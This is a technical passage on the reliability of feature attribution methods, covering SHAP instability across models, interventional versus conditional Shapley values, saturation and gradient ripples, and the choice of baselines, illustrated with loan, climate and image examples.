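Attributions usually differ more between models of different types than between models of the same type. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, and compared SHAP values only for cases where all five predicted the same class. The rank correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Over all pairs, 35% of correlations fell below 0.5. On census data, SHAP attributed a boosted tree model's income predictions mainly to marital status, relationship and occupation,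 and the logistic regression's to education, sex and age. An auditor checking for sex discrimination could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which model the company chose.

These figures probably overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two models can predict the same class with very different probabilities, and because the study used different SHAP algorithms for the trees and the logistic regression. Its boosted tree models agreed perfectly across training seeds, probably because the software's default settings involve no randomness, so each seed produced the same model. That agreement is therefore weak evidence for the study's conclusion that chance in training plays no role. When the study compared neural networks with one another, 34% of the correlations were below 0.5.

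The freight study found a similar spread across model types. The average Jaccard index was 0.44, and one pair of models shared only one top-five feature. But the random forest consistently beat the linear and neural models. The more accurate models relied mainly on quantity, price and weight, while the weaker ones relied more on the destination country, so discarding the weaker models would remove some of the disagreement. In *CASHomon Sets*, Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026) searched several model types at once and kept only near-optimal models, and feature importance could still vary substantially between types.

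Caraker and colleagues report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. This figure doesn't measure how many features changed places in each dataset. Results ranged from near-perfect agreement to almost none, so users can only find out how stable an attribution is for a particular problem by retraining the model and comparing the attributions.

### Reporting a range or a shared ordering

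Whether instability matters depends on the purpose. If a lender has to explain a decision its model has already made, that model's attributions are the relevant ones, because the lender used no other model to make it. Caraker and colleagues still see a problem for lenders, since the main reason given to an applicant could be income under one seed and debt-to-income ratio under another. The lender can truthfully report what its model relied on, but should not present it as the reason this person is a credit risk.

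For claims about the data, the user should train several models, keep those whose held-out error is within a stated distance of the lowest, and compute the same attribution for each. In the copied-feature example, the score for x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 3 and the score for x₂ from −2 to 0.5. The two scores sum to 1 in every model, so it is safe to say that the two income fields together contribute 1, even though neither field has a stable score.

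An average alone would hide how much the models differ. The three models' attributions average 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂, which are the attributions of another equally good model, 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) summarizes 1,000 near-optimal models more informatively, listing each feature's minimum, maximum and mean importance next to its importance in the best model. Apicella and colleagues suggest reporting the standard deviation, or how often each feature appears among the top few.

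To decide whether one feature really ranks above another, Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between their importance scores by its standard error:

Z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

Here M is the number of models, at least five. If |Z| is below 1.96, they treat the order as unstable. They recommend averaging over at least 25 models, which they say reduces reversals to below 1%. That cannot hold for two features with exactly equal importance, because their order in the averages is still random, so it is more accurate to report a tie.

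Laberge and colleagues report only what all the good models agree on. They first check that the models agree on whether the prediction is above or below the average. They then keep the features whose attributions have the same sign in every model, and rank one feature above another only if every model does. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

They illustrate it with five neural networks trained on simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ play identical roles, x₃ matters less and x₄ has no effect. At the chosen input, four of the networks ranked x₂ above x₁, and averaging would have kept that order. The fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x₁ above x₂. The partial order therefore leaves x₁ and x₂ unranked, places both above x₃, and drops x₄ because the sign of its score varied between networks. In the house-price study, the best-fitting model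 gave the lack of a garage a clearly negative score for the cheapest house. The sign varied among other models whose error was at most 200 dollars higher, so the partial order left this feature out.

This caution can leave the user with few conclusions, because the models will agree on almost nothing if the user tolerates too much extra error. Agreement may also be an accident when the user has trained only a few models. For example, the score of x₁ is at least as large in absolute value as that of x₂ in all three copied-feature models, but not in the equally good model x₂, whose attributions are 0 and 1. Laberge and colleagues can check the whole set mathematically for some types of model, including linear models, but for neural networks a user has to rely on a sample.

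A moderate sample of models may be enough to rank features by importance. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares importance rankings from small sets of decision trees with rankings from 10,000 near-optimal trees. On a bank dataset, the ranking from the single best tree had a correlation of −0.22 with the full set's ranking, while the ranking from the best 100 trees had a correlation of 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.89.

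### Saturation

Even an accurate and stable model can have a shape that makes some attributions misleading. A model is saturated in a feature if its output doesn't change with that feature near the input but does change further away. The loan model caps income, and its gradient for income is zero for applicants with incomes of 3 and 2.1. If both incomes fall by 0.5, the first applicant's score stays the same, while the second's falls by 0.4. The vanishing gradient of a probability close to 1, described earlier, is another example.

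A simple check is to vary one feature over a realistic range, hold the others fixed and plot the output. For income, the line would rise until income reaches 2 and then go flat. The user can still report the zero gradient along with the range where it applies, for example "changes in income have no effect as long as income stays above 2". Such plots are impractical for thousands of pixels, but a feature with a near-zero gradient and a large occlusion score is worth examining further.

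Integrated Gradients captures the slope below the cap if it samples that part of the path. For an applicant with income 100, debt 1 and a guarantor, sampling at the midpoints of 20 equal intervals starts at income 2.5. This is above the cap, so every sampled slope is zero and income receives an attribution of 0 instead of 2. With 300 intervals, income receives 2. A completeness check reveals the error, because the attributions from 20 points add up to 0 while the score has risen by 2.

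### Gradients that change rapidly

A tiny ripple in a model's output can dominate its gradient. Take the function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 × sin(1000 × (x₁ − x₂))

The output never differs from x₁ by more than 0.01, so x₂ hardly matters. But the slope of the ripple is its height times its frequency, 0.01 × 1000 = 10, which is ten times the slope of the main term. Moving x₂ from 1 to 0.99686 leaves the prediction at 1 and has these effects, with a zero baseline:

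| | At (1, 1) | At (1, 0.99686) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (11, −10) | (−9, 10) |
| Integrated Gradients | (11, −10) | (1, 0) |
| Shapley values | (1.01, −0.01) | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Occlusion | (1.01, −0.01) | (0.99, −0.01) |

The gradient's signs reverse. Integrated Gradients is also unreliable here, because the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays where the ripple's slope is steepest, so averaging along it does not cancel the ripple's effect. Checking completeness does not reveal the problem, since the attributions still sum to the correct total, 11 − 10 = 1. Shapley values and occlusion compare outputs at well-separated points, so a ripple of height 0.01 can barely affect them.

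Deep networks can have such ripples in many directions at once. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, consist of many linear pieces. The output is continuous where two pieces meet, but the gradient jumps, so a small change to an image that crosses many of these borders can alter the gradient map without changing the prediction. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Ghorbani and colleagues in which minor changes to an image substantially altered its attributions but not the prediction. Those changes were constructed deliberately, so the experiments show that the problem exists but not how often ordinary noise causes it.

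Training does little to prevent ripples that don't affect the model's output on the training data. If x₂ always copies x₁ in that data, the sine term above is zero there. Lin and colleagues describe one remedy from earlier research, which keeps only the part of the gradient that points along the data. Here that means equal changes in x₁ and x₂, and the result is (0.5, 0.5) at both inputs, as it is for all three copied-feature models.

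A user can check for unstable gradients by adding noise about as large as the measurement error to the input and recomputing the map several times. If the map changes a lot while the prediction does not, the gradient is still correct for an infinitesimal change at that input, but it is a poor guide to which features matter. Averaging the maps gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. For the function above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 brings the average to (1, 0), and the user should report that this average explains the smoothed model.

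### Which methods need a smooth model

The gradient and gradient times input need a slope at the input that also holds for changes of the size the reader has in mind. Integrated Gradients needs slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input, and an output without jumps. Decision trees don't meet this condition because their output changes in steps. If a tree outputs 1 for incomes above 2 and 0 otherwise, its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients therefore assigns 0 to an income of 3, while occlusion correctly assigns 1.

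Occlusion, Shapley values, permutation importance and LIME need only the model's outputs, so they work on trees as well as networks. However, LIME's coefficients summarise the model well only if it is roughly linear across the neighbourhood from which LIME draws its altered copies of the input.

Lin and colleagues prove that a limit on how quickly a model's output can change also limits the instability of scores from methods that remove features. Suppose that moving the input by a distance δ never changes the output by more than L × δ. An occlusion score or Shapley value that replaces missing features with fixed baseline values is a difference between two outputs, or an average of such differences, so it can change by at most 2 × L × δ. For the rippled function, L is about 14.9 and the distance was 0.00314, so the limit is about 0.09, and the actual changes were below 0.02. The gradient has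 no such limit, because L restricts the model's slope but not how abruptly that slope changes. In a deep network, L can be so large that the limit is of little practical use, and the noise check is then worth running on removal methods too.

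## Checking for correlated features and unrealistic inputs

Most attribution methods, including occlusion, permutation importance, LIME and Shapley values, run the model on altered versions of the input. Freiesleben and König object that these inputs often lie far from any training data, not that they are altered. The model's output on such an input is an extrapolation, and models that fit the same data equally well can extrapolate very differently.

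### How correlation produces unrealistic inputs

Suppose a lender records income and rent in standard deviations from the average, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. If an applicant has a value of 2 for both, a method that removes rent by setting it to the average creates an applicant with income 2 and rent 0. Each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination is very rare. If the data follow a normal distribution and the measure of distance allows for the correlation, about 12% of real applicants are further from the average than (2, 2), and only about 1 in 37,000 are further than (2, 0).

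The same thing happens with images. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) combine some pixels of a handwritten digit with pixels from other images, as a Shapley calculation does. The resulting pictures are highly unrealistic.

High accuracy on held-out data doesn't ensure that a model is reliable on unrealistic inputs, because held-out data contain the same gaps as the training data. For example, the input (1, 0) never occurs in the data for the three copied-feature models from the previous section, so we can't use those data to determine which model is right there.

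Even when a method evaluates only realistic inputs, its attributions can depend on unrealistic changes to them. For the copied-feature models, Integrated Gradients follows a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that contains only realistic points, since x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The attributions for 3x₁ − 2x₂ are still 3 and −2, because each slope measures how the output would change if one copy moved without the other.

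Permutation importance has this problem even in linear models. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that shuffling feature j in a least-squares regression raises the total squared error by an average of

2 × βⱼ² × Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²

where βⱼ is the feature's coefficient, x̄ⱼ its average, and the sum runs over the rows. The correlation between features does not appear in the formula. If both copies have a variance of 1, shuffling x₁ and x₂ raises the mean squared error by 2 and 0 for the model x₁, by 0.5 and 0.5 for the average of the two, and by 18 and 8 for 3x₁ − 2x₂. The last model's features look far more important, although it predicts no better than the others.

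Reliance on unrealistic inputs also makes it possible for someone to make a model's explanations misleading.

### Interventional and conditional value functions

Researchers mainly use two versions of v(S), the value function in a Shapley calculation. In both, x_S stands for the known values and X_R for random values of the remaining features:

Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

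The interventional version draws the remaining features from the whole dataset, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that share the known values. If the lender knows the applicant's income is 2, the interventional version fills in rents with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The conditional version fills in rents with an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, matching the rents that people with this income pay.

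Interventional and conditional Shapley values go by several names. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists "marginal" for interventional and "observational" for conditional, and Frye and colleagues write "off-manifold" and "on-manifold". The term "SHAP value" can refer to either version. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one by assuming that the features are independent.

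If the features really are independent, the approximation is exact. Knowing x_S then reveals nothing about the other features, so the two expectations are equal for every set S, and so are the Shapley values. With correlated features they separate gradually. For a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ whose features follow a joint normal distribution with averages of 0, variances of 1 and correlation ρ, the scores for x₁ are:

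Interventional: β₁x₁

Conditional: β₁x₁ + ½ρ(β₂x₁ − β₁x₂)

The model f = x₁ does not use x₂. At the input (1, 1), the conditional score of x₂ is still ρ/2, where ρ is the correlation between the two features. The score is therefore 0.05 when ρ = 0.1 and 0.45 when ρ = 0.9.

### Copied features under both versions

For the copied-feature models, suppose x₁ and x₂ average 0 in the data. Before either feature is known, each model's expected output is 0. Once we know that x₁ = 1, x₂ must also be 1, so the conditional expected output is 1. The same holds if we learn x₂ first, and learning the other feature afterward doesn't change the expected output. Each feature therefore adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, for an average of 0.5.

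| Model | Interventional scores of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 3x₁ − 2x₂ | 3 and −2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The conditional scores no longer depend on which of the equivalent models training happened to produce. This is useful to scientists, who don't care which one it was. Frye and colleagues also show that as a model approaches the best possible one, its conditional scores come closer to describing how well each feature predicts the outcome. They tested this on survey data by predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They retrained a random forest on every subset of the ten features, 1,024 models in all, and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results matched the conditional scores of the one model trained on all ten features.

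However, conditional scores assign 0.5 to x₂ for a model that does not use it. They also don't show how far off the third model would be if the two features stopped matching.

Conditional scores also depend on which features are being explained, even when the model stays the same. A third copy of income that no model uses would reduce every score from 0.5 to 0.33. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) found this effect in health data on 25,535 people in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received a conditional score although the model did not contain it, and the scores of the other features shrank. They suggest using this effect to detect a model that depends on an excluded sensitive feature through its correlates,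 but admit that an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same.

Conditional scores can have the opposite sign to a feature's effect in the model, so reading them as effects can give the wrong direction. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example with the model 100x + y and three equally common inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, but y has a conditional score of about 16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). The score at (1, 1) is negative because half of the cases with y = 1 have x = 0 and a very low output, so learning that y = 1 makes x = 1 less likely and lowers the expected output.

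### The case for interventional scores

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's real properties from the numbers entered into a program. Income and rent may influence each other in reality, but entering a different income in the form doesn't change the rent field. The inputs cause the program's output, and finding the effect of one input requires setting it without changing the others. The interventional value function is the expected output after such an intervention. Janzing and colleagues therefore think that Lundberg and Lee's approximation is the correct value function and should replace the definition it was meant to approximate.

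Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar view from an axiom called Dummy, which requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output. Their linear model, trained on records of 442 diabetes patients, used only three of the ten available features. The conditional method also gave non-zero scores to the other seven. Someone checking whether the model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does.

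They also found that conditional scores are hard to compute from real data. If no other row shares any of the input's exact values, as is common with continuous measurements, a single known feature identifies the row, so all features get equal scores whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Averaging over similar rows avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

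### The case for staying near the data

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, object that features in real data are rarely independent, so software that assumes independence may give very wrong explanations. They developed several ways to estimate the conditional version. One assumes the features follow a normal distribution. Another, the Gaussian copula, keeps each feature's own distribution and assumes a normal pattern only for the dependence between features. A third gives more weight to training rows whose known features resemble the input's. The width of that weighting matters a great deal, because a very wide one treats all rows alike and gives the interventional result. Aas and colleagues found this third approach works well when only a few features are known, and they recommend combining it with one of the others when more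 are known.

In a simulation with three normally distributed features and a linear model, all the conditional estimates were more accurate than standard Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05, but accuracy was measured against the true conditional values. Janzing and colleagues found the interventional scores more accurate in a similar comparison, but they measured accuracy against each feature's coefficient times its distance from its average, which is the interventional value for a linear model. Each method estimated its own target well, but these experiments can't show which target is right.

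Frye and colleagues ran a test that does not assume the answer in this way. They simulated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that is either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, which made the case an outlier. An isolation forest model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy. A correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five highest scores. Interventional Shapley values failed to do this in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds of cases with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often. The interventional calculation failed because it mixes values from different rows, which creates new outliers.

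This is good evidence that unrealistic inputs can ruin an explanation of a nonlinear model. It is weaker evidence of how well conditional scores would work in practice, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact distribution of their simulated data and did not have to estimate it.

The type of model explains part of the disagreement. Janzing and colleagues experimented with linear models, and Sundararajan and Najmi's diabetes model was mostly linear too. A linear model follows the same formula everywhere, so its output is predictable even for an unrealistic input. Frye and colleagues worked with forests and neural networks, whose outputs can be arbitrary for inputs unlike the training data. We can use the argument from causes to establish how intervening on the inputs would change the output, but a user may have no reason to care about the output for an applicant who could not exist.

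### Letting the purpose decide

Chen and colleagues think both versions are legitimate and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They support this with two experiments.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They then set up to ten of each applicant's features to the average, in the order of their interventional or conditional Shapley values, and recorded the predicted risk. Following the interventional order reduced the risk much more than following the conditional order. As they partly acknowledge, this had to happen, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The experiment is therefore a useful illustration but not independent evidence. It also changes only the model's inputs,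 and a real applicant may not be able to change one feature without affecting others.

Their data combined the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by interventional scores, because a gene the Lasso had dropped could still receive credit through genes correlated with it.

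An Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with interventional scores. Fitting it took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Scientists who want to spread credit among correlated features can therefore do so when they train the model.

Freiesleben and König accept that unrealistic inputs reveal something about a model, which can help with debugging or robustness checks. For most other purposes, they argue, people want to know how the model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent, and an explanation that depends on extrapolation becomes very hard to interpret. This is a fair objection to the idea that being "true to the model" justifies an attribution for any purpose. The interventional version is easiest to defend when the altered input could actually reach the model.

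| Question | Suitable version |
|---|---|
| What happens to the score if one field changes or fails and the others stay the same? | Interventional |
| Does the model use this input at all? | Interventional, since a feature that the model does not use always gets 0 |
| What does this value, with everything that usually accompanies it, suggest about the model's output? | Conditional |
| Which features carry information about the real outcome? | Conditional, if the model is accurate |

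### What to do with a real dataset

A table of pairwise correlations is a start for measuring dependence between features, but it can miss a feature that several others determine together. If total debt is the sum of three independent debts of equal variance, its correlation with each is only 0.58, even though the three determine it completely. It is safer to predict each feature from all the others and check the accuracy on held-out data. A flexible model will also find curved relationships that a correlation coefficient misses.

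**Dependent features can be scored as a group.** The two copies' scores add up to 1 under the conditional version too. Aas and colleagues propose combining individual Shapley values into scores for groups of dependent features. *groupShapley* (2021) instead calculates Shapley values for the groups directly, so the features in a group are always known or unknown together. If the groups are independent, the interventional and conditional group scores are equal, so the user doesn't have to choose between them.

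Adding up the individual scores in a group of features can give a different result from scoring the group as one feature. For the model x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with all inputs at 1 and a zero baseline, each feature gets 1/3, so x₁ and x₂ together get 2/3. If the pair is treated as a single feature, it gets 1/2, the same as x₃, because setting either one to zero makes the output zero. The user should report which calculation they used. Grouping also hides differences within the group, so an auditor who wants to know about one feature should keep it separate.

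**A user can test how unrealistic the altered inputs are.** Aas and colleagues compare rows with a scaled version of the Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account. The same kind of distance can measure how far an altered input is from the average. In the income and rent example, it is 2.1 for the real applicant and 4.6 for the altered one. For data with a more complicated shape, the user can train a classifier to distinguish altered rows from real ones. If it does little better than chance, the altered inputs are probably realistic enough.

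Another test is to run all the near-optimal models from the previous section on the altered inputs and compare their outputs. If the models agree on real data but diverge on the altered inputs, as the copied-feature models do at (1, 0), the attributions depend on extrapolation. Agreement on the altered inputs is weaker evidence, because similar models can extrapolate in the same wrong way.

If the altered inputs fail these tests, the user can form larger groups or switch to a conditional method. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes three replacements for permutation importance and reports that they reduce or eliminate extrapolation. The first is a conditional form of model reliance. The second uses knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the correlations of the real ones. The third restricts the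 inputs used for accumulated local effects, a method that adds up the results of small changes to a feature.

**A report should name the value function it used.** Sarpong and Commey think this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based attribution, and the name of the software may not reveal it. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), TreeSHAP, the widely used version for decision trees, offers an interventional calculation, the default in recent releases, and a "path-dependent" one. The path-dependent calculation takes its probabilities from the tree itself. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP roughly followed the interventional scores in their drug data, so users should not report its scores as conditional. The R package shapr estimates conditional values in several ways, so its users should also report the estimation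 method.

Another variant draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features. This can change even the total of the scores. If two features are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, the model x₁ × x₂ has an average output of 0.5 on the data, but 0.25 when the features are drawn separately. At (1, 1), where the model outputs 1, the scores therefore add up to 0.5 using the data average and 0.75 using separate draws. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this variant the clearest of those they compared, although it produces the most unrealistic inputs, so an explanation that people find clear may still describe how the model treats cases that never occur.

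## Choosing and reporting the baseline

A complete attribution explains why the model gave this output rather than the output at the baseline. Even a linear model needs a baseline, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline*. If the model multiplies feature i by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results, the attribution is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

The familiar answer, wᵢxᵢ, is correct only for a baseline of zero.

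### One applicant, three baselines

The applicant in the loan model has income 3, debt 1 and a guarantor, and scores 2. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give these attributions, in the order income, debt, guarantor:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, −0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 2, 0) | −2 | (2, 0.5, 1.5) | 4 |

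The second baseline is a person with income 2, debt 1 and no guarantor. Income is already at the cap, so raising it from 2 to 3 adds nothing to the score. The debts are equal, so debt explains none of the difference. The guarantor therefore gets the full one-point attribution.

The third baseline is a person with no income, a debt of 2 and no guarantor. On the path from this person to the applicant, the slope for debt is −(1 − α), which still averages −0.5. But debt now falls by 1, so its attribution is −0.5 × −1 = 0.5. The slope for the guarantor equals the debt, which falls from 2 to 1 and averages 1.5.

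Debt's attribution score is therefore negative, zero or positive for the same model and applicant, because the applicant owes more than the first baseline, as much as the second and less than the third.

If the background distribution contains the first two baselines in equal numbers, the attributions are (1, −0.25, 0.75). They sum to 1.5, which is the applicant's score of 2 minus the average baseline score of 0.5. Income's attribution is 2 against one baseline and 0 against the other, so the average of 1 describes neither comparison.

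Averaging attributions over several baselines can also give a different result from using the average baseline. Suppose half of the background applicants have income 0 and half have income 4. The applicant's income gets an attribution of 2 against the first half and 0 against the second, for an average of 1. Against the mean income of 2, it gets 0. *Explaining the "Why"* (2026), which attributes changes in business and other measures to their causes, recommends using a distribution of baselines when any single baseline would be noisy or arbitrary.

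### Four baselines for one climate prediction

Mamalakis and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the global temperature signal caused by external influences such as greenhouse gases. Its input was a simulated map of one year's temperatures with 10,512 pixels. For the 2022 map, the network predicted 15.4°C. They explained this prediction with four baselines:

| Baseline map | Output at baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
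|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With a baseline of zero, the attributions show why the Earth is not at freezing point, and the tropics are a sensible answer to that question. But a scientist who wanted to know which regions distinguish 2022 from the nineteenth century would overlook the Himalayas if they left the baseline at zero.

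Mamalakis and colleagues used both Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks. For each baseline, the two methods produced almost identical maps. Comparing one method's map from the zero baseline with the other's from the 1850–1880 baseline would have shown a large disagreement, which a researcher could have mistaken for a difference between the methods.

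### What speaks for each choice, and how it fails

**Zero** is simple, and many programs use it by default. It works well where zero means absence, as with debt or a guarantor. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives a medical example where it fails. A model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero for the high predicted risk, although such a reading would be fatal.

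When the baseline is black, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give black pixels a score of zero, because replacing black with black changes nothing. Sturmfels and colleagues showed this on Inception V4, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The network correctly classified a killer whale, but the attributions did not highlight the black parts of the animal. With a white baseline, white pixels would score zero instead.

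One remedy is to set each baseline pixel to whichever extreme is further from that pixel's value in the photograph, so that no pixel matches its baseline. But this baseline is a crude negative of the photograph and may still show the whale's outline, so it doesn't represent missing information.

Data preparation can also change what zero means. Many pipelines standardise a feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so zero then represents the feature's average. Gradient times input always uses zero as its implicit baseline, so anyone using it sets the baseline when they decide how to scale the data.

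**The mean** is a suitable baseline for explaining what sets a case apart from the average. A feature at its average value then gets 0, however strongly the model relies on it. The mean may also describe an impossible case. If 30% of applicants have a guarantor, the mean applicant has 0.3 of a guarantor.

A blurred copy of the image can serve as a baseline because people intuitively recognise the lost detail as missing information. But a pixel in a smooth area hardly changes when blurred, so it gets little credit, and the attributions favour edges and fine texture. Random noise avoids this bias, but some noise pixels will match the original by chance, so users should average the attributions over many draws.

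**Training samples** make realistic reference points. Sturmfels and colleagues describe expected gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over training images. No single colour is then automatically ignored, but the calculation needs more samples to give stable scores. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), expected gradients also often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

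**A chosen comparison group** is often the baseline that best fits the user's question. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses only harmless traffic as the background for SHAP, so the attributions explain how a suspicious connection differs from harmless ones. Its Kernel SHAP version, which estimates Shapley values by regression, also repairs each mixture of a suspicious and a harmless record so that it passes the paper's validity checks. A lender could similarly compare a rejected applicant with approved ones.

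The choice of group can also be abused. A lender who wants to hide the role of debt could compare this applicant only with people whose debt is 1, and debt would get a score of 0. *RelShap* (2026) cites earlier research in which manipulated or heavily skewed backgrounds substantially distorted SHAP explanations. According to the paper, choosing between the training data and the full dataset makes a negligible difference as long as both have the same distribution.

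**A neutral input** lies on the model's decision boundary, so the attributions explain what pushed the case to one side. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) attributes this idea to Izzo and colleagues but leaves it out of the experiments because the method was available only for certain types of network and had no open-source implementation.

There is usually more than one neutral input. If the lender approves scores of 1 or more, the baselines (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both lie exactly on the boundary. The first gives attributions of (0, 0, 1) and the second gives (1, −0.5, 0.5), so only the second gives income any credit. This is a problem for Mamalakis and colleagues' view that classification needs only a single baseline, one that favours no class.

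### Experiments that compare baselines

Sturmfels and colleagues tested the image baselines by deleting pixels. For 1,000 correctly classified photographs, they ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones with an average or blurred value, and measured how far the correct class's score fell. Training samples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test deleted pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline can do better when it matches the test's replacement value.

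In another test, Sturmfels and colleagues deleted a box around the centre of each attribution map. All the baselines performed about equally and only slightly better than random maps, possibly because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph. They decline to name a best baseline.

Haug and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five tabular datasets, including spam emails, credit-card fraud and criminal reoffending. They computed attributions with four methods, replaced the highest-ranked features with noise, and measured the loss of predictive performance. Constant values, blurring, Gaussian noise centred on the input, and training samples all did well. (A table's columns have no natural neighbours to blur with, so they averaged over 1,000 random column orders.)

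Uniform noise, which had done well on photographs, often did little better than a random baseline on tables, if at all. Haug and colleagues suspect that values drawn evenly from a column's whole range look too little like real data. The maximum-distance baseline was also weak, perhaps because it can pick an outlier. No baseline was best in every case, so a good result on images is little reason to use the same baseline on a table.

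### How much disagreement between methods comes from baselines

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that different baselines cause most of the disagreement between methods. One of the paper's simulated features has a slope of 1 and an average of 2. When its value is 2, its attribution is about 2 with a zero baseline and about 0 with a mean baseline. Changing the baseline could therefore move the feature from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

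They then simulated data in which the target is the sum of the separate effects of 12 features. They repeated each setting 200 times with newly trained networks and measured how well the attributions correlated with the known effects over 1,000 test cases. Correlations were high for Integrated Gradients and related methods with a mean baseline, and for fast approximations of Shapley values. With standardised features, even the methods with a built-in zero baseline mostly agreed with these methods. Plain gradients were an exception, as was a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

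The result supports their argument, but the design makes agreement likely. When effects add up, changing the baseline shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount in every case, which doesn't affect a correlation. With interactions, the shift varies between cases. In the loan example, changing the baseline from (0, 0, 0) to (0, 2, 0) raises the applicant's debt attribution by 1, from −0.5 to 0.5. For the same applicant without a guarantor, it rises by 2, from −1 to 1. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they left out interactions and correlated features, so their finding may not extend to real data where these are strong.

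They also tested whether the methods could pick out the 10 features that mattered among 20. Methods that averaged over many baselines did this better than those with a single mean baseline. With a single baseline, an important feature gets a low score whenever its value is near the baseline. Averaging over many baselines reduces this problem.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, studied a system that does have interactions, the Lorenz-63 equations. These are a simple three-variable model of convection whose solutions trace a two-lobed butterfly shape. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the state a short time ahead, and its forecasts were almost perfect (R² = 0.9999). Because they knew the equations, they could also calculate reference attributions without the network.

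The methods fell into three groups: plain gradients; gradient times input and LRP; and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with an explicit baseline. Signed scores from the first two groups were almost uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02). Each group came closest to the reference scores calculated with its own kind of formula. Excluding one LRP variant, the sizes of the scores from the two groups of attribution methods had correlations of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other group's. These groups differ in their formulas as well as in how they set a baseline, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

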